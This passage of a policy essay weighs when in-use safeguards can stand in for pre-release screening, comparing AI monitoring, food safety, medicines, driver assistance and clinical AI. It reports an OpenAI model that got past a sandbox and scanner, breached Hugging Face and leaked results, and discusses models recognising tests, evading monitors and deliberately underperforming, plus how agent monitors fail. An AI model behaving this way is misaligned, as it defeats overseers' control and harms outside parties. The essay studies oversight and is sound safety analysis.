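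The paper also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, first by testing knowledge and safe behaviour, then by gathering evidence in realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment as one source of such evidence, in which the device runs on real cases without affecting care so that researchers can find errors before any clinician relies on it.

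Monitoring after release may have to include the general-purpose model the device is built on, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another company often supplies that model, so a device could change without its maker changing anything. FDA's paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any action.

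### Who measures performance and who can stop the tool

Relying more on monitoring makes sense only if someone does it and can act on what they find. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before the 2021 evaluation. Wong and colleagues say hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally, and they urge local testing.

Even a modest hospital can run a local test, but it takes time. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year, 2.2% of them involving sepsis, will see about 110 cases in that year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about nine percentage points. The hospital must also identify the cases without relying on the alerts, or it will overlook the patients that both the model and the staff missed. Smaller hospitals could pool their data, though the four-site study shows that a pooled average can hide large differences between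 sites.

A hospital can replace a failing tool, as the four health systems did when they moved their alerts to Epic's new version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Publishing a better sepsis model did not remove the weaker one from use, whereas Tesla could send its Autopilot remedy to nearly every affected car.

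Hospitals may also come to depend on a tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, without showing staff the results, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. The best time for a silent test is therefore before staff begin to rely on the tool.

An individual doctor can ignore an alert but usually can't correct a badly chosen threshold for the whole hospital. Yet, as Sánchez notes, the doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The doctor therefore bears much of the responsibility despite knowing the least about the tool's overall error rate.

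Before introducing a tool, a hospital could decide who may suspend it and what result would require suspension. For example, it could suspend a sepsis model that catches fewer than half of the year's 110 cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail that test by chance only about 1% of the time, while one as weak as Epic's first version was in 2021 would almost certainly fail. But the hospital could have used the weaker model for a year before finding out.

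## When safeguards in use can stand in for screening

Regulators, hospitals and AI developers have all released products when tests could not determine how dangerous they were, and relied on people or other safeguards to catch problems during use. The table compares these cases on the points that most affect whether a safeguard can substitute for screening.

| Case | What screening missed | Who or what had to act | Measured in use? | Who bore the harm | Could release be reversed? |
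|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Persistent attempts to get round barriers | A monitor, then the employee using the model | A little, through a small replay and several weeks of use | Mostly OpenAI, potentially outsiders | Yes, except for what had leaked |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | How much the model could help attackers | Classifiers, Anthropic's staff and vetted partners | Interruptions yes, missed misuse no | Potential victims of attacks | Yes, by closing access |
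| Open-weight models | What a model can do after retraining | Whoever runs a copy | No, because nobody can see all the copies | Victims of misuse | No |
| Raw stuffed chicken | Salmonella in packs nobody sampled | The cook | Yes, through outbreaks, a test kitchen and a survey | People who ate it | Only for packs not yet eaten |
| Summer Gulf oysters | Which oysters were dangerous | The diner, and later the processor in California | Yes, over 20 years in California | The diner | Only for oysters not yet eaten |
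| Medicines | Rare harms and harms to small groups | Doctors, pharmacists and patients | Sometimes | Patients and their pregnancies | Only for future doses |
| Driver assistance | Rare situations and fading attention | The driver | Crashes yes, but without comparable mileage | People in the car and others on the road | Yes, by software update |
| Clinical AI | Poor accuracy at some hospitals | The reviewing clinician | Well in MASAI, late or never for many tools | The patient | Yes, one hospital at a time |

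In most of these cases someone could stop further use, but that does not undo earlier harm. Some of the best measurements come from food, partly because outbreaks leave patients whom health departments can count, but someone who misuses an AI model may leave no trace that its developer can see. Eight cases can't show how often substitution succeeds, especially since failures attract more study than successes, but they are more useful for showing why it fails.

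### Deriving the conditions

The expected harm from a release depends on a few quantities. Let *q* be, as before, the probability that the hazard is present given everything the tests found. Let *N* be the number of sessions a day and *f* the fraction that would cause harm if the hazard is present and nothing intervenes. The safeguard prevents a share *m* of that harm, the average harm in such a session is *h*, and someone stops the use after *T* days. The expected harm is then

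$$R = q \times N f \times (1-m) \times h \times T$$

Good screening lowers *q*. When screening is weak, *q* stays high or unknown, so the other quantities have to keep the harm down. Substitution is therefore defensible only under these conditions:

- The worst plausible harm has a limit, so *h* can't be enormous.
- The safeguard works without the goodwill of those it restrains. Otherwise *m* collapses when they resist.
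- Someone has measured its effect in real use. Otherwise *m* is a guess.
- It does not fail in the same cases as the screening, because *m* has to hold for the hazards that the tests missed.
- Detection and shutdown are faster than the harm, which keeps *T* short enough to matter.
- Someone has the power and the duty to stop use. Otherwise *T* has no limit.
- Third parties who may suffer the harm have protection.

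The formula counts harm without regard to who suffers it, so it can't justify protecting third parties in particular. That requirement rests on fairness.

### When stopping 80% is enough

Suppose an AI service handles 1 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 10 a day. A monitor that stops 80% of the harmful sessions leaves 2 a day, or 60 over 30 days.

Whether 60 is tolerable depends on what happens in each session. If a typical session leads to a fraudulent $200 refund, a month of failures costs $12,000. The operator can compensate the victims and use the failures to improve the monitor.

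Now suppose each harmful session that gets past the monitor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6% in the first 30 days and 52% in a year. Learning from failures helps much less here, because the first serious failure may already be a catastrophe.

To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, the monitor would have to stop about 99.97% of harmful sessions. By the rule of three, showing that its miss rate is this low would take roughly 11,000 staged attempts with no misses. Real attackers might also try methods the staged attempts did not include.

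### How the cases bear on the conditions

Developers can sometimes establish a limit on harm without reliable screening, by looking at what the system can reach. A Tesla moving slowly through a car park can do only so much damage, whatever mistakes its software makes. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, notes that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone first identifying every dangerous behaviour. Such a limit is hardest to establish for open-weight models, because their developers can't control what a copy connects to, and some biological harms could spread far beyond the first victims.

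Thalidomide's pharmacy check works even if a patient would rather skip a pregnancy test, whereas the licence on an open-weight model restrains only people who are willing to obey it. Most cooks and drivers want to avoid harm, but some still misunderstood the product or stopped paying attention, so a safeguard that needs constant attention from well-meaning people can be almost as fragile as one that relies on hostile people to cooperate.

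With an AI agent, the safeguard may have to restrain the model itself. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues for enforcing limits outside the model and keeping evidence that others can check. It draws on computer security, where designers stopped trusting components and began checking their requests. It also draws on science, where failed replications led researchers to register their plans in advance and share data. The approach is sensible, but OpenAI's long-running model got past a sandbox and a scanner that were both outside the model. External limits therefore still need testing, even though they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

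California's oyster rule has the clearest measurement in use, while the FDA could not determine whether many of its restricted-drug programmes worked. A large supply of incident data would not necessarily solve this problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, identify four ways in which such data can mislead:

- The event that operators count may be a poor measure of safety.
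- Nobody may know how much use produced the events.
- The conditions of use may differ between the systems under comparison.
- The organisation that collects the data chooses what to record.

Using safeguards in place of screening assumes that they protect people about as well as better screening would. This implies a comparison between systems, which is the subject Lin and colleagues address. They cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. The study needed mileage data that public crash databases lack, and Waymo's involvement gives outsiders a reason to want independent replication. OpenAI's monitoring raises the same conflict between access to data and independence, because only the company knows how many sessions it monitors.

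Safeguards that stand in for screening need to fail independently of it. Checks on DNA orders meet this requirement because they work the same way whether or not an AI model helped the buyer. The requirement is harder to meet for driver assistance in glare, because the cameras and the driver can lose sight of the road together. It is also harder to meet for some AI models that are getting better at both recognising tests and avoiding monitoring, since screening and safeguards could then fail together.

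### Stopping an agent in time

A monitor that decides when to stop an AI agent has to balance delay against false alarms. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests a rule that weighs the evidence after every step. The operator first chooses a reference violation rate *p*₀. After *t* steps with *K* violations, the monitor calculates how much better a higher rate *r* explains the record:

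$$\left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K}$$

It averages this ratio over many values of *r* and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of stopping an agent whose violation rate never exceeds *p*₀.

A simplified example uses one alternative rate, *r* = 0.5, with *p*₀ = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05, so the threshold is 20. Each violation multiplies the ratio by 5, and each clean step multiplies it by about 0.56. Two violations at the start bring the ratio to 25, so the monitor stops the agent.

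Across 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks, the full rule cut violations by 68%, from 12.00 to 3.81 per run. Live monitoring reduced violations even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the current statistic. Nearly four violations per run still occurred because the monitor had to gather evidence before stopping. A rule like this suits violations that do little damage individually. It would be a poor defence if the first one could be catastrophic, and it can't count violations that nobody detects.

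In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the original breach, which supports the claim that monitoring can be fast enough. The model's upload to GitHub weakens that claim, because other people copied the result before OpenAI closed the page.

An alert is also useless if nobody can act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that detection without authority to intervene may leave a hazard in place. The US Department of Agriculture had evidence of repeated Salmonella failures at Supreme Beef but lacked the power to close the plant. Anthropic had the power to suspend Fable 5, but the government order created the immediate duty to do so. Hospitals can usually turn off a sepsis model, but a bad one can stay in use if nobody is responsible for measuring its performance.

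AI developers still often set this duty themselves, and a voluntary promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but report that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

### People who did not choose the risk

The law sometimes excuses sellers because customers already know of a danger. A Texas product-liability provision on products that ordinary consumers know to be unsafe lists oysters, along with sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco and butter. But people can know that raw oysters carry some risk without knowing who may die from them. In the four-state survey described earlier, only half of raw-oyster eaters knew that people with liver disease should avoid them.

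Even a fully informed customer can't accept a risk for someone else. The child whom a Tesla hit beside a school bus had not agreed to Autopilot's conditions, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test. Compensation helps, but it can't repair every injury. When bystanders face the harm, restrictions on the system should carry more weight than instructions to the user.

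Every weakness matters more when harms are catastrophic, but the conditions can partly make up for one another when harms are small. A slow shutdown may then be acceptable if each incident is minor, and a less effective filter may be enough if few people can use the system.

California's oyster rule nearly meets all the conditions, but processors treat the oysters before sale. The rule is therefore better evidence for changing a product than for relying on a safeguard during use.

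### Laws and standards that rank safeguards

Medical device manufacturers already follow rules about which safeguards to try first. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the international standard for managing risks from these devices. A manufacturer should first make the design inherently safe, for example by making a single-use device impossible to reuse. If that is not possible, it should add protective measures such as barriers or alarms. Information and training for users come last.

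The standard also requires the manufacturer to verify that its measures work and to estimate the risk that remains. If that risk is still unacceptable and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon development. It must also check that its safeguards have not created new risks. In the clozapine programme, for example, compulsory blood tests could protect patients, but paperwork kept others from treatment.

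ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, ranks some measures that depend on people higher than the workplace hierarchy does. BSI lists gloves and alarms among protective measures, whereas the workplace hierarchy puts gloves last. An alert from OpenAI's session monitor could therefore rank fairly high under ISO 14971, even though a user has to decide how to respond. Evidence that users respond well would still be needed.

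European law has a similar order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, explicitly calls it an "order of priority". The EU AI Act uses almost the same three steps for high-risk AI systems but leaves out that phrase. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible
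2. use mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate
3. give information to the organisations that deploy the system, with training where appropriate.

The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. Even with safeguards in place, providers have to test the system before it goes on the market, using measures and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand. Data from monitoring after release then feeds back into the assessment.

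These rules have limits as a guide to frontier models. Article 9 concerns high-risk systems, while the act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The article's main list of risks is also limited to those that are known or reasonably foreseeable, so an unknown hazard may enter the process only after monitoring reveals it. And people could dispute what is "technically feasible" when a safer design would make a model less capable.

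The European Commission's *Article 14* describes human oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist after the act's other requirements have been applied. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. The clinical trials suggest that awareness alone may not be enough, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

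US product law reaches a similar conclusion about warnings. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998), a worker mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim despite a prominent label warning that it could explode. He thought the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. His employer had not provided a working mounting machine, one of the precautions on the label.

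The manufacturer argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning. The court disagreed, relying on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. The Restatement says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A warning may fail to reach users, as with oyster diners. Users may also be inattentive, as with drivers, or have too little reason to obey the warning, as with people who misuse AI models.

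The court treated the warning and the alternative design as factors for a jury to weigh. It did not rule that every product with a safer alternative is defective. The jury heard that competitors used a stronger design by the early 1980s and that the manufacturer adopted one in 1991, a year after making this tyre. Under the Restatement, adequate warnings are also normally enough when no safer design is reasonable.

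That exception could matter for AI. Removing hazardous biology documents from training data may sometimes be a reasonable alternative design, since *Deep Ignorance* found that doing so caused little loss of general ability. In cybersecurity, removing the knowledge that attackers need could also remove knowledge that defenders need. But even if no safer design exists, warning users does little to protect against those who intend harm.

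### The dispute over staged release

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It favours iterative deployment, which starts with limited, monitored use and expands as the company learns. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a service that opens with 1 million sessions a day would have about 100 faults on the first day. A service that opens with 1,000 sessions a day would have about one fault every ten days, and the operator could stop it after the first if someone noticed the fault.

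Staged release is a good way to learn about faults that are visible and cause limited harm, but it is not the only way. Developers can also replay past conversations, and hospitals can run tools silently on real cases.

Better statistics can also help developers decide when they have tested enough. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new type of failure by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 types have appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that certifies when this chance is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the procedure gave tighter upper limits on it than two methods based on Good–Turing. Developers can check the result repeatedly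 during testing without invalidating it.

Such a limit concerns how often new failures will appear, not how harmful they will be. In a service with 1 million sessions a day, a 0.1% chance per session would still mean about 1,000 sessions a day with new failures. The limit also applies to real use only if the test runs resemble real use, which evaluation awareness makes harder to ensure.

A more basic objection is that advanced AI does not fit the usual pattern of building, testing and then releasing a product. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives two reasons: developers can't yet reliably judge the safety of a finished AI system, and a system may do serious harm before release.

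In one simulated evolution experiment, a researcher tested digital organisms in an isolated environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, but they reproduced faster outside it. They couldn't reason about tests the way a modern model can, so a system can give misleading test results without understanding what testers want.

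The Hugging Face break-in later supported Korzekwa's second reason, because the models were still in testing. His objection also applies to staged release if the first stage begins only after a dangerous model exists. However, product regulation covers more than the pattern he criticises. Food regulators inspect production processes, and medicines regulators restrict use and withdraw drugs. Korzekwa accepts that such rules may help in combination with others, and he does not offer a complete alternative.

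The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a policy organisation, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that testing before release is necessary but insufficient. Someone could steal or leak a dangerous model even if the company decides not to release it. An agent that keeps learning in use may also become quite different from the version testers examined. CFG therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development.

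Requiring safety guarantees before training would avoid some harms that safeguards in use cannot prevent. But a regulator deciding before training has even less evidence about the particular model than a tester has afterwards. Strict guarantees could block harmless systems, and weak ones might provide little safety. CFG also recommends international cooperation to reduce competition. Without it, a ban in one country might move development elsewhere.

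Controls on training conditions are a more modest option because they do not require predicting exactly what the finished model will do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it studied smaller runs and checked its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems.

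OpenAI also required its strictest security for training and evaluation involving Astra or cyber models, and left many jobs paused until they met the new standard. A developer can therefore require safeguards before training without waiting for a conclusive test. The weakness of this voluntary system is that OpenAI decided both when to pause and when its evidence was good enough to continue.

Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For most hazards, staged release and controls before training can work together, with containment protecting people while developers learn what a model does. The disagreement is harder to settle for hazards so severe that even a small first stage would be too dangerous. Korzekwa and CFG have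 the better argument there, as long as such a hazard is plausible for the system in question.

### Safety cases that rest on safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so weak screening directly undermines it. A control case is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low even if the model has that capability.

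In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, the reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would expect for a deployment decision, although the case may also have served research purposes. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. They also doubted that behavioural tests could give enough assurance for a very high-stakes release without evidence about the model's internal workings.

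A control case can begin by assuming the worst. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their hypothetical developer then works through four steps:

1. Experts write harmful requests that represent the route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time.
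3. The developer adds the effect of safeguards it has tested separately, such as the time an attacker needs to get a new account after a ban.
4. A quantitative model combines these delays with estimates of how long attackers would persist, then calculates how much risk the assistant adds.

Suppose 100 attackers would keep trying for at least three months, 15 for at least nine months and 10 for at least a year. If success takes a year without the assistant, 10 succeed. If an unprotected assistant cuts this to three months, all 100 succeed. Safeguards that add six months raise the time to nine months, so 15 succeed, and the assistant adds 5 successes instead of 90. These figures are invented, and estimates of how long real attackers would persist would be very uncertain.

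After release, the red team keeps looking for new attacks, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes a set limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, but stress that the number is a placeholder. The developer also has to estimate how much risk would arise if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that month. This requirement is valuable because it tests whether the developer could respond before the harm became unacceptable.

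The safety case depends less on capability tests for the hazard it names, but it still needs screening for other risks. It rests on the claim that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one route. Clymer and colleagues define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, so the argument does not cover well-funded expert groups. The case also depends on the model behaving in the safeguard tests as it would in use, which it may not do if it can tell that it is being tested.

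A safety case can rely on safeguards for a known or suspected hazard if the developer assumes the hazard is present and has strong evidence that the safeguards work. But those safeguards are not evidence that no other serious hazard exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. If someone steals the weights, the context changes and an argument based on the developer's filters no longer applies.

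Developers' published plans have not always provided enough evidence for such a case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 50% on evidence that its assurance processes would be sufficient. The framework described only "potential" ways to assess safeguards and did not cover the "Critical" risk level. In August 2026, OpenAI said Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to eWeek, OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework.

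Monitoring records alone would not substitute for screening. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that AI agents need checks during use, but that these checks can't replace evidence from other stages. Most of the monitoring research it reviews describes a particular safeguard without connecting it to the system's requirements, simulations and records for auditors. A developer may therefore know that its monitor raised an alert but be unable to show which safety claim the alert supports or undermines.

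### Whether substitution discourages better tests

Accepting safeguards in place of screening could make developers less willing to improve their tests. For a company that may release a model whatever the tests find, a better test costs money and could reveal something that delays the release. Food regulation offers some support for this worry. Regulators relied on cooks to kill Salmonella but made it illegal to sell ground beef contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7, so meat companies had less reason to look for Salmonella.

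How much a better test is worth to a company depends on what happens when a test is inconclusive. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a year, and a better test costs $2 million and has a 40% chance of showing convincingly that they are unnecessary. If the company must use safeguards until it has such evidence, the test would save it an expected $4 million in the first year, before subtracting the cost of the test. If the company may release without safeguards until someone proves a hazard, the same test saves it nothing and might add costs.

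A precautionary rule can therefore encourage testing, but only if a good result is achievable and someone other than the developer judges whether it is convincing. A developer that judges its own results has an incentive to design an easy test. Evaluation awareness also weakens the incentive to test, because even an honest developer may struggle to produce a negative result that others believe. If the chance of producing one falls from 40% to 10%, the expected benefit falls to $1 million, less than the test costs.

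Regulators could also permit deployment for a limited period and require better tests before a developer expands access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting AI agents, with stricter requirements for more autonomous systems and more sensitive uses. Publishing the hazards that earlier tests missed would let outsiders check whether screening is improving.

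Developers who rely on safeguards still have to test them, and Anthropic's red-teaming and OpenAI's incident replays both required substantial work. This testing may take effort away from finding new hazards. A red team that attacks a biology filter looks for ways past it, and could become very good at this without discovering a danger that the filter was never designed to block.
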